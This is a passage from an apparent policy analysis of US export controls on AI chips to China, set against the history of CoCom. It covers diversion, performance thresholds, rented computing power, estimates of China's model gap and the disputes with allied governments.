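| September 2026 | Accuses six companies of distillation | Denial | AI dialogue and incident channel within three weeks |
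| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing power | Threatens countermeasures | Leaders meet three days later; dialogue session unclear |

China mostly retaliated against US technology restrictions with trade measures of its own, but it broke off security talks because of disputes over Taiwan, which it regards as its territory. When it halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, its Foreign Ministry said that American arms sales to the island had ruined the political atmosphere for them. In August 2022, two months before the first AI chip rule, China had cancelled several military meetings and suspended talks on climate change and other subjects after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

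This suggests that a large arms sale to Taiwan is a bigger danger to the AI dialogue than another chip rule. There are too few cases to be confident, though, and Taiwan may have been partly a pretext for suspending the nuclear talks. China was expanding its arsenal in 2024 and had long been reluctant to discuss it, so it gave up little by suspending them. Xi still joined Biden in the nuclear statement four months later. Beijing seems to treat talks that could constrain its forces differently from a declaration that doesn't.

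Taiwan remains a source of dispute in the relationship that supports the AI dialogue. In May 2026, American officials said China wanted Trump to block a future arms sale, according to a PBS report carried by WHYY. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major disruptions to relations.

China's habit of answering trade measures with trade measures is less reassuring now than it was in 2024. The Geneva meeting was separate from trade negotiations, whereas the new dialogue began within them. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could end because the officials responsible have stopped meeting, even if Beijing never decides to link the talks to chips.

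### Cooperation that would cost something

The record up to December 2026 suggests that chip controls do not rule out all safety cooperation with China. The two governments agreed on AI talks, a nuclear statement, a dialogue and an incident channel while Washington kept adding restrictions. But these agreements did not require either government to give up a weapon, delay a model or open a data centre to inspection. Beijing could have accepted them while deeply resenting the controls, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a limit that hurt its interests.

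The incident channel will probably provide the first evidence of whether controls and safety cooperation can coexist. A drill would show whether anyone answers, but a report of a serious accident that the other side hadn't yet noticed would show much more, because the caller would be admitting a failure and revealing something about its technology. Such a call from China soon after a new American restriction would be especially informative.

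The dialogue may also face a harder test in Congress. MacCarthy reports that the Senate's defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips; the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips; and the MATCH Act, which is intended to push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. If these become law and China still sends technical experts to the next session, supporters of separate tracks will have better evidence than they have from Shenzhen. If China continues the tariff talks but cancels the AI session, that would support Triolo's view that the controls keep it away. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so China has reasons unrelated to AI to stay polite until then. Its response to a new restriction would therefore be more revealing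 in a month without a summit.

None of this would show whether the two countries can agree on limits. That would become clear only if at least one of them gave up something it wanted. China might stop a company from releasing the weights of a dangerous model, even though open releases are how Chinese developers win users abroad. The United States might hold back a training run that its leading company was ready to start. Each would then want proof that the other was doing its part.

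## How much technology got past the controls, under CoCom and now

Chip controls can give safety researchers more time only if they keep technology out of China for long enough to matter. Soviet buyers and spies got a great deal of controlled technology past CoCom, yet the Soviet Union never caught up in computers and microelectronics. People still disagree about how much CoCom contributed to that lag, and it is also hard to tell how much today's controls explain why Chinese AI is behind.

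### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Baltic Shipyard

Between 1982 and 1984 two companies from CoCom countries helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, sold it eight milling machines, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. All eight machines went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad. Four could control movement along nine axes at once, and the other four along five. The extra axes let a machine follow the twisted surface of a propeller blade more exactly, which reduces the noise that sonar operators listen for when they track a submarine.

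CoCom's rules banned the sale, and the sellers knew it. Toshiba Machine sold through the trading house Itochu and a smaller firm, Wako Trading. Wako's licence application described a large vertical lathe instead of the equipment being sold, and included a signed contract for reassembling the lathe abroad. Japan's trade ministry didn't notice the deception.

The US government learned of the sale at the end of 1986, four years after it began, when a Wako employee named Kumagai informed on the companies. Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine in April 1987 and arrested two executives in May. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, roughly $16,000, and gave the executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year. The parent company's chairman and president had to resign. The United States restricted imports from Toshiba Machine and penalised Kongsberg, and the affair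 became a crisis in the American alliance with Japan.

Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar machines. French officials excused those sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

Accounts differ on how much quieter the machines made Soviet submarines. Duncan Hunter, a US congressman, said the sale had halved the distance at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones, and that making up for it would take thirty new submarines costing $30 billion. Lind and Mastanduno describe the submarines with the new propellers as "untrackable by NATO sensors". The Pentagon concluded only that the sale had contributed to a recent rapid improvement.

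There are good reasons to doubt that the machines made most of the difference. A list drawn from a Norwegian police report shows that about 140 machine tools with Kongsberg controllers went to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1985, and that Toshiba made only nine of them. Many of the others were simpler machines, and some of those sales may have been legal. But the Baltic Shipyard received three French machines with four or five axes, also for propellers, in 1975 and 1976. The Soviet navy's Victor III submarines, which were quieter than their predecessors, entered service in the late 1970s, before Toshiba delivered anything.

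Propellers are also only one source of submarine noise. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), published before Washington knew about Toshiba, lists an acoustic analyser that Soviet military intelligence had obtained to make submarines quieter. The Toshiba machines probably did improve the propellers, but Hunter credits them with the results of a quieting programme that was already years old.

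### What American intelligence found

Toshiba was one of many suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints a CIA report from that April, which attributed the "overwhelming majority" of the militarily significant technology the Soviets had acquired to Soviet and East European intelligence services. The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, put the share at about 75 per cent that year. Because this share covers only technology the Soviets obtained, it doesn't show how much of the technology they wanted was kept from them by the controls.

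The CIA counted more than 300 firms in Western Europe that belonged to the Soviet Union or its allies, and more than twenty in the United States. If such a firm was registered in the United States, it could legally buy and study controlled equipment. It broke the law only if it tried to send the equipment or related data abroad without a licence. Dummy companies bought machines for making microchips, then shipped and reshipped them to hide the destination.

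A good deal of useful technology reached the Soviet Union legally. Western companies sold more than $1.5 billion of equipment for the Kama truck plant, and by 1981 Soviet forces in Afghanistan were driving trucks built there. The CIA concluded that officials could seldom trust a Soviet promise of civilian use.

The 1985 Pentagon paper gave far more detail. It named no author, but Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at one in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, telling his correspondent that the "graphics and style" might look familiar. The paper's figures relied partly on documents from a KGB engineer code-named Farewell.

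Farewell's papers showed how the Soviet Union collected Western technology to order. Weapons designers asked for particular machines or documents. A commission in Moscow approved the requests, set a maximum price for each and passed them to the intelligence services, the trade ministry and other collectors. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year. Collectors wholly or partly satisfied about a third of them each year and kept trying for the rest. They brought back 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents annually, and researchers used half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents. This material helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year. For example, Soviet designers estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years.

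The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the two-thirds of requests left unmet each year as a strong sign that Western controls and counterintelligence had some effect. A rough calculation suggests that the controls delayed Soviet engineers much more often than they stopped them. If every outstanding request had a one-in-three chance of success each year, collectors would have met 1 − (2/3)³ of them, or about 70 per cent, after three years and about 87 per cent after five. The average wait would have been three years. The real pattern was surely less even, because collectors got the easy items first and never got some of the others.

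The figures probably overstate the benefit. Soviet officials produced many of them to show how well their programme was doing, and a project could count as benefiting even if Western documents only shortened one stage. The Pentagon, which published the figures, was arguing for tighter controls. *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, a press article on the 1982 findings, notes that people broadly agreed about the size of the Soviet effort but not about the damage.

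Estimates of the American lead don't settle the matter either. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to a lead of about two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from ten or twelve years in the mid-1970s to between four and six in the mid-1980s. Mountain's estimate is closer to the department's figure for the mid-1980s than to its figure for the mid-1970s, so the two were probably measuring different things. Neither separates the lead that controls created from the lead that American companies would have had anyway.

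Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, was more cautious. In 1981 he judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped delay Soviet progress. The evidence still doesn't seem to support a much stronger claim.

### Obtaining technology and using it

Some historians think CoCom mattered less than the Soviet economy. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviets obtained much of the technology they needed but couldn't use it well. Factory managers had to meet production quotas. Installing an unfamiliar machine interrupted production and put the quota at risk, while a successful innovation earned a manager little. Suppliers of parts and materials were hard to find because each industry answered to Moscow and had few dealings with the others. At one chemical plant, managers made the British supplier expand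 an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip and built a factory to make it, Western companies were selling something better. The Soviets copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept part of its model number. The 1985 Pentagon paper said that copying might soon run into problems, since copying a more complex chip meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering the manufacturing steps. Each copy would need better Western equipment and much more time, so the Soviets would fall further behind.

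The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, however, contains a US intelligence estimate that calls the assimilation of Western technology "a major factor" in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s. This is compatible with the view that the Soviets were poor at absorbing Western technology if the armed forces, which had first claim on the best engineers and equipment, absorbed much more of it than civilian industry did.

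CoCom probably made Soviet absorption worse even when it failed to keep a machine out, so bad absorption and the embargo aren't rival explanations. A factory that buys a machine openly gets training, spare parts and repairs from the maker, whereas one that buys it through a dummy company usually has to do without.

Lind and Mastanduno expect China to do much better than the Soviet Union did. Its companies compete in world markets, buy from suppliers everywhere and have spent decades learning from foreign partners. China now makes about 80 per cent of the world's exported solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, two industries in which it started behind. It can also steal designs through cyberattacks, which the Soviets couldn't. When the controls cut off SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, SMIC used an older kind to make chips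 only a generation or so behind the best, though it wastes more chips in the process.

Solar cells and batteries are imperfect evidence about advanced chips, because no government was trying to keep the necessary equipment from China. SMIC is better evidence. It has adapted to the controls, but they still hold it back.

The Soviet case also differed because an engineer might need only one sample of a Western chip to copy it. A Chinese AI company can use a smuggled chip the same day, but it gets only that chip's computing power and needs thousands more to train a large model. The effect of leaks therefore depends on how many AI chips get through, and a few shipments matter much less than the Toshiba machines did.

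### Diverted chips

Small quantities of AI chips are easy to smuggle because a few fit in a shoebox, but a supercomputer needs thousands. Chinese buyers set up companies in places such as Singapore, Taiwan and India and order chips through them. Lind and Mastanduno cite American officials who say that a shell company can be set up in days but may take investigators years to uncover. The New York Times found that more than a dozen organisations linked to the Chinese state had bought restricted chips.

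Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in the first six months of the second Trump administration. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because any estimate has to start from the cases that journalists, traders and investigators have uncovered and then allow for the ones they missed.

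Prosecutions give firmer figures, but only for smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. At the same assumed price, that is about 5,000 chips, well below the lowest estimate for 2024. The same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China under licence.

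Enforcement also depends on how much conflict with Beijing Washington is willing to risk. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China (2026)*, which draws on CNN's reporting, describes a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that is a large buyer of Nvidia chips. American officials began investigating it in 2024 in an inquiry into foreign firms suspected of diverting chips to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the Commerce Department's reluctance to designate the company as a potential security threat. Trump defended the delay, saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China".

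This complicates the idea that Washington can keep export controls and diplomacy apart. If officials hold back an enforcement case to protect relations with China, the controls weaken without any change in the rules, and nobody outside the government can tell how often it happens.

The rule Commerce issued that month adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers likely places for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if the exporter reports the sale. Congress is considering bills that would make chips easier to track.

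### Performance thresholds

Some technology gets through because the performance threshold is in the wrong place. This threshold is the computing performance above which a computer or chip needs an export licence. Officials have to set it high enough to exempt ordinary products and low enough to cover the ones that worry them, but chip designers keep changing the performance of both.

In the 1990s the United States set its export limits for computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less. An operation on 32-bit numbers, for example, counted as two-thirds of one on 64-bit numbers. The United States raised the limit for civilian buyers in China five times between July 1999 and January 2002.

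| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every fifteen months. Officials kept raising the limit because ordinary business computers kept approaching it. A buyer could also link several permitted machines to get the power of a forbidden one. The United States abandoned MTOPS in 2006.

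The AI chip rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A "Mac", or multiply-accumulate, is the basic step in running a neural network, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these steps a chip can do in a second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. It then multiplies the result by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many steps on numbers half as long gets the same score.

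Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It can do 74 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 can do about 495 trillion, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

The original October 2022 rule covered chips that had a computing-power score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia kept the computing power of its existing chips, slowed their connections and went on selling to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, dropped the connection-speed condition and added lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. One of those limits was 2,400, and Nvidia's H20 scored about 1 per cent below it.

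TPP leaves out a chip's memory speed, which often limits how fast a trained model can produce text. The H20 has faster memory than the much more powerful H100. This helps explain why Washington decided to restrict the H20 in April 2025 even though it was under the limit. Washington reversed that decision in July.

In January 2026 the government added a limit on memory bandwidth and relaxed the treatment of chips below both limits. According to the Federal Register (2026), officials previously would normally have refused a licence for an H200. They now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

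| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Main licensing limit, since October 2023 | 4,800 | None |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review, since January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The H200 scores more than three times the main licensing limit and still needs a licence, but US officials no longer refuse applications by default. The new limit for this treatment is just above the score of the MI325X, a rival chip from the American company AMD, so officials seem to have set it to fit products already on sale.

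The conditions are fairly demanding. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips before export. The buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching them over a network. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. But if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, that last condition would let it send China up to 500,000, more than three times the middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024. A decision about a threshold can therefore let through more computing power than smuggling through shell companies does.

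### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also get the chips it wanted by renting them abroad, which is called remote access. Emily Weinstein, a technology policy researcher, said in 2023 that it was "totally legal" for any Chinese company to use Nvidia's A100 through a cloud provider. The American rules covered the movement of chips, and renting a chip this way does not move it.

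The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that Commerce filed on 16 November, restricts the renting of computing power by controlling the chips themselves. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to get one, so as of December 2026 much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent may still be running.

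"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the H200's score gives about 760 chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model of December 2024, on chips that calculate at roughly the same speed as an H200. A company renting 760 H200s could repeat that training in about five months, but it could not train today's largest models in any reasonable time.

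The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that work as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent from several unconnected providers and stay below the limit at each. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model for customers, since each request can go to a different data centre.

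There is also an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these less dangerous. But they run on the same chips as other AI, so someone has to check what a social media company does with a cluster it rents for recommendations.

The exemption and the limit both leave room for evasion, but enforcement is probably the bigger uncertainty. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Commerce, which has to enforce it, had resisted it for some time, according to CNN's sources. McGuire, who wants much tighter controls, still welcomed the rule as the "first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes"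 in a year and a half.

Lawyers may challenge how the Commerce Department reads its powers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department control remote access directly, wherever the chips came from and whoever owns them.

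US rules now make it easier for a Chinese company to buy H200 chips for a data centre in Shanghai than for its own data centre in a third country. Officials review the first kind of purchase case by case but apply a presumption of denial to the second. Fear of diversion partly explains this, but the opposite preference would make more sense for safety, because Washington could more easily inspect or cut off chips outside China.

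### How far the controls have set China back

Chinese AI companies are clearly short of computing power. The smuggling is good evidence of this, because companies wouldn't pay smugglers for chips they could easily buy. McGuire also estimates that China's output of AI computing power this year is about 2 per cent of America's, and that Huawei's best chip is five times worse than Nvidia's.

Chinese models, though, are much closer to American ones than those numbers might suggest. Before the May summit, McGuire put the gap at about eight months. Mallaby put the delay from the controls at about six months. A large difference in chips might produce a small gap in models for several reasons. Chinese developers have used imported, rented and smuggled chips as well as Chinese ones, and have learned to do more with less computing power. They can read published research and, American companies complain,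 train on the outputs of American models. A leading model also needs only one sufficiently large training run, whereas a country's total computing power determines how many experiments its researchers can try and how many people can use the resulting models.

The whole gap can't be the work of the controls. A simple way to separate the causes is:

observed gap = gap without controls + delay from controls − ground regained by other means

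Only the total gap between Chinese and American developers is observable, not the separate effects that produce it, so people who think the controls have done little and people who think they have done a lot can both cite it as evidence. Suppose Chinese developers would have been five months behind even without controls, because they started later and spent less, that the controls added another five, and that copying American models removed two. The observed gap would be eight months. It would also be eight months if those figures were two, seven and one.

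The equation does imply that the controls' net effect on China's leading models cannot exceed the current gap between US and Chinese models, unless China would have overtaken the United States by now without the controls. If McGuire's estimate is about right, that effect is at most eight months. The effect on how widely China can use AI could be much larger.

Some of the present shortage is probably Beijing's choice, since its objections seem to have kept Chinese companies from buying the H200s that Washington had approved by mid-May. Any resulting delay comes from China's policy of relying on its own chips rather than from US export controls.

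The early years of the controls are also a weak test of them, because Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's modified chips until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and chips stay useful for years. McGuire expects the gap in quality between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's to grow. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to weaken over time as the target adapts and allies lose patience. Both forecasts could be right, with Chinese chips falling further behind while more foreign chips get past the controls.

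Eight months is short compared with the years of delay that American officials claimed for CoCom, but Soviet weapons took many years to develop. If Amodei is right that AI progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026, an eight-month lead now means a much bigger difference in capability than it did in 2024. Even a leaky control might therefore give American developers a useful lead.

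## Why allied governments resisted the controls, under CoCom and now

How long the American lead lasts depends partly on other governments. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so the United States can't keep this technology from China by itself. It also needed allied help to keep technology from the Soviet Union. The allies usually gave less help than Washington wanted, and twice in the 1980s the disagreement became a crisis.

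### Who pays for an embargo

If one country refuses a sale, a competitor abroad can make it. The first country then loses the money, and the rival still gets the machine. So each supplier country would like the others to refuse while its own companies keep selling.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the United States and one ally are the only makers of a machine, and a rival's orders for it are worth 10. If both countries sell, each earns 5. If only one sells, it earns 10. If both refuse, denying the rival the machine is worth 12 to the United States but only 4 to the ally, because the rival threatens the ally less.

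| | Ally sells | Ally refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States sells** | US 5, ally 5 | US 10, ally 0 |
| **United States refuses** | US 0, ally 10 | US 12, ally 4 |

The ally does better by selling whatever the United States does. The United States can foresee this, so it sells too, and each gets 5, when refusing together would have given them a total of 16. The United States can change the ally's choice by threatening a penalty of more than 6 for selling, or by paying it a little more than 6 to refuse. The payment would still leave the United States better off than if both sold.

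In CoCom's early years Washington relied mostly on aid, and later it turned to penalties.

Allies seem to have more to lose from controls today, and less to gain, than they did under CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade, according to Lind and Mastanduno, and Soviet forces stood close to many of them. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It poses no direct military threat to Germany or the Netherlands, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it. The chairman of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

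### Shorter lists and the end of the China differential

CoCom's embargo list grew sharply during the Korean War. After the fighting stopped in 1953, European governments wanted their eastern markets back. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in February 1954 that he favoured substantially relaxing the controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members made large cuts to the list that August and again in 1958.

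Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, say that commercial considerations forced Washington to accept cuts to the list of controlled goods. But these concessions may have helped the embargo, because governments enforce a control more willingly if they believe in it. Lind and Mastanduno judge that the embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after the members had settled on a narrower list of militarily important goods.

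The 1954 cuts left the China differential in place. Britain had long traded with China, and its colony Hong Kong depended on that trade. British officials argued that the extra controls were pointless because CoCom already let members sell many of the same goods to the Soviet Union, and China could get them from there. Easing the embargo on China was much harder politically for the United States, which had recently fought Chinese troops.

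In the spring of 1957 the United States offered to drop some of the extra controls on exports to China. Britain wanted to drop them all, and the talks in Paris failed. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would control exports to China no more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union. Most other CoCom members followed within months. The United States kept its own near-total ban on trade with China until 1971. American exporters lost sales, but China could buy most of the embargoed goods from other countries.

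### Exceptions and American motives

A government that couldn't get an item off the list could still ask for an exception to sell it. Lind and Mastanduno put exceptions in the thousands a year during détente, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,087 requests counted in 1977. Either figure is large for a committee meant to enforce an embargo. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some members ignored the rules. French officials excused one sale of milling machines by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits.

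By the 1980s, according to Bown's *The Return of Export Controls* (2023), the allies also suspected Washington of helping American companies by defining controlled products to cover European and Japanese exports but not competing American ones. A technical limit can easily have this effect, even by accident, if one country's companies make the models just above it and another's make those just below. Bown doesn't show that the suspicion was correct, and American companies had the opposite complaint. Washington controlled many products that CoCom didn't, so European and Japanese firms made sales that American firms had to refuse.

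The allies also objected to Washington using export controls as a diplomatic tool. To influence Soviet behaviour, Carter administration officials restricted exports of oil exploration equipment and ordinary computers that CoCom allowed. At other times the State Department wanted to ease controls to encourage the Soviets to agree on arms control. American businesses complained of "light switch" diplomacy, and the allies refused to turn CoCom into a political instrument.

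The same objection would apply to Mallaby's proposal to trade chip controls for a safety agreement with China. The Netherlands and Japan have given up sales of certain machines on security grounds. If Washington then offered Beijing access to those machines, the Dutch and Japanese governments could reasonably ask whether the threat had been real. If it offered only American chips, Dutch and Japanese companies would keep losing business while Nvidia recovered its own. Either way, Washington would need to consult both governments before making the offer.

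### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. Companies in West Germany, France, Italy and Britain had contracts to supply equipment for it. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and make Europe depend on Soviet gas. European governments wanted the gas, and the jobs during a recession. Many also thought that trade kept relations with Moscow calmer.

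After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This stopped General Electric from delivering rotors that European manufacturers needed for the pipeline's turbines. But a French company could make the rotors under a General Electric licence. On 18 June 1982, to prevent this, Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The order applied even to existing contracts for equipment that CoCom had not embargoed.

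The European governments told their companies to honour their contracts. France ordered its firms to do so in July, and in August Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid several companies from obeying Washington. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France's foreign minister accused Washington of declaring "economic warfare on her allies". The British were especially angry because the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union.

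When the equipment began to leave European ports in late August, Washington restricted the suppliers' access to American goods and technology. It first restricted two French companies, one of them a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Texas, and then added British, Italian and West German ones, but the suppliers kept delivering.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He said the allies had agreed on a firmer common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but France promptly denied joining any such agreement. According to a history quoted by Lind and Mastanduno, the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected". Gas reached western Europe through the pipeline in 1984.

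The penalty failed partly because it was too small to outweigh the contracts and partly because European leaders couldn't be seen to obey an American order about their own companies. Legal authority over a foreign company is much weaker if that company's government orders it to disobey.

### Penalties after Toshiba

Washington had a better case in the second crisis, because the sale of Toshiba and Kongsberg equipment to the Soviet navy broke rules that Japan and Norway had accepted. On 1 July 1987 nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Some American politicians wanted to penalise the Japanese government as well. Investigations showed that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain. The governments of those countries then found further offences by their own companies.

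Congress passed a trade law in August 1988 that penalised both companies but did not cut them off completely. The US military depended on some of their products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. For future breaches of CoCom's rules, the law allowed the government to ban a foreign company's imports, exclude it from government purchasing and sue it for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. Bown cites an estimate of $8 billion for new submarine-tracking capabilities in the Toshiba case, far below the $30 billion that Hunter claimed.

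Bown points out that heavy penalties could make allies less willing to put a product on the list. Suppose listing a machine costs an ally's companies $50 million a year in lost sales, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that one of them breaks the ban and faces an $8 billion claim. The expected cost of the claim is $80 million a year, more than the lost sales. The ally can avoid both costs by voting against the listing, and under CoCom's unanimity rule one vote was enough to block it. CoCom dissolved before anyone could tell how much this mattered in practice.

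The law that made penalties harsher after the Toshiba affair also removed many controls that only the United States applied. This addressed one of the American companies' complaints and brought the US control list closer to its allies' shorter one.

### Wassenaar's deadlock and the way round it

Under CoCom, the members who blocked American proposals were allies, whereas in Wassenaar Russia can veto changes to the common control lists. Adding an item to a list can take up to three years even if no member obstructs it, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*. Because Wassenaar names no target country, it would be a poor basis for controls aimed at China even if Russia left.

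Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agree on small changes to its control lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), from a meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 December, lists updates to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement does not mention semiconductors or quantum computing. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

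Some members have responded by controlling the blocked items themselves, an approach that officials call "Wassenaar minus one". *EU updates dual-use control list*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden have adopted national lists. The lists differ in wording, legal form and coverage, which makes it hard for a company operating in several of these countries to know what it may sell.

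The European Union has since partly replaced them with a common list. The EU list used to copy what Wassenaar and the other international regimes had agreed. In a new regulation, the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes were agreed in 2024 and noted that all the member states had accepted further controls. It therefore added those controls to the EU list, including some on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

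The EU tightened its export controls again in 2026. According to the Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the September update covers some advanced computing chips, equipment for inspecting the masks used in chip printing, and machines that clean silicon wafers. The changes took effect on 20 November. Russia can still block changes to Wassenaar's lists, but that no longer stops the EU from updating its own.

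This falls short of a new CoCom. Each EU government still decides whether to license a sale, and the list doesn't oblige it to refuse sales to China. If the Netherlands licensed a machine that the United States would have refused, suppliers would again have an incentive to undercut each other, even though both countries list the machine.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the circuits on the most advanced chips. The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep these machines from China. SMIC turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are made by ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

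When Washington restricted American chipmaking equipment in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan had not committed to matching controls. Both agreed to their own in early 2023. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch did so only "under significant duress", with American extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background". China's ambassador to the Netherlands had already warned that following Washington would have consequences.

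Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Netherlands' in September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile equipment. China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Allied law explains only part of the remaining gap. The Dutch relied on an EU rule that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 law to require licences for 23 types of equipment. So CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a critique of proposed American legislation, overstates the legal limits when it says neither government can control items outside Wassenaar.

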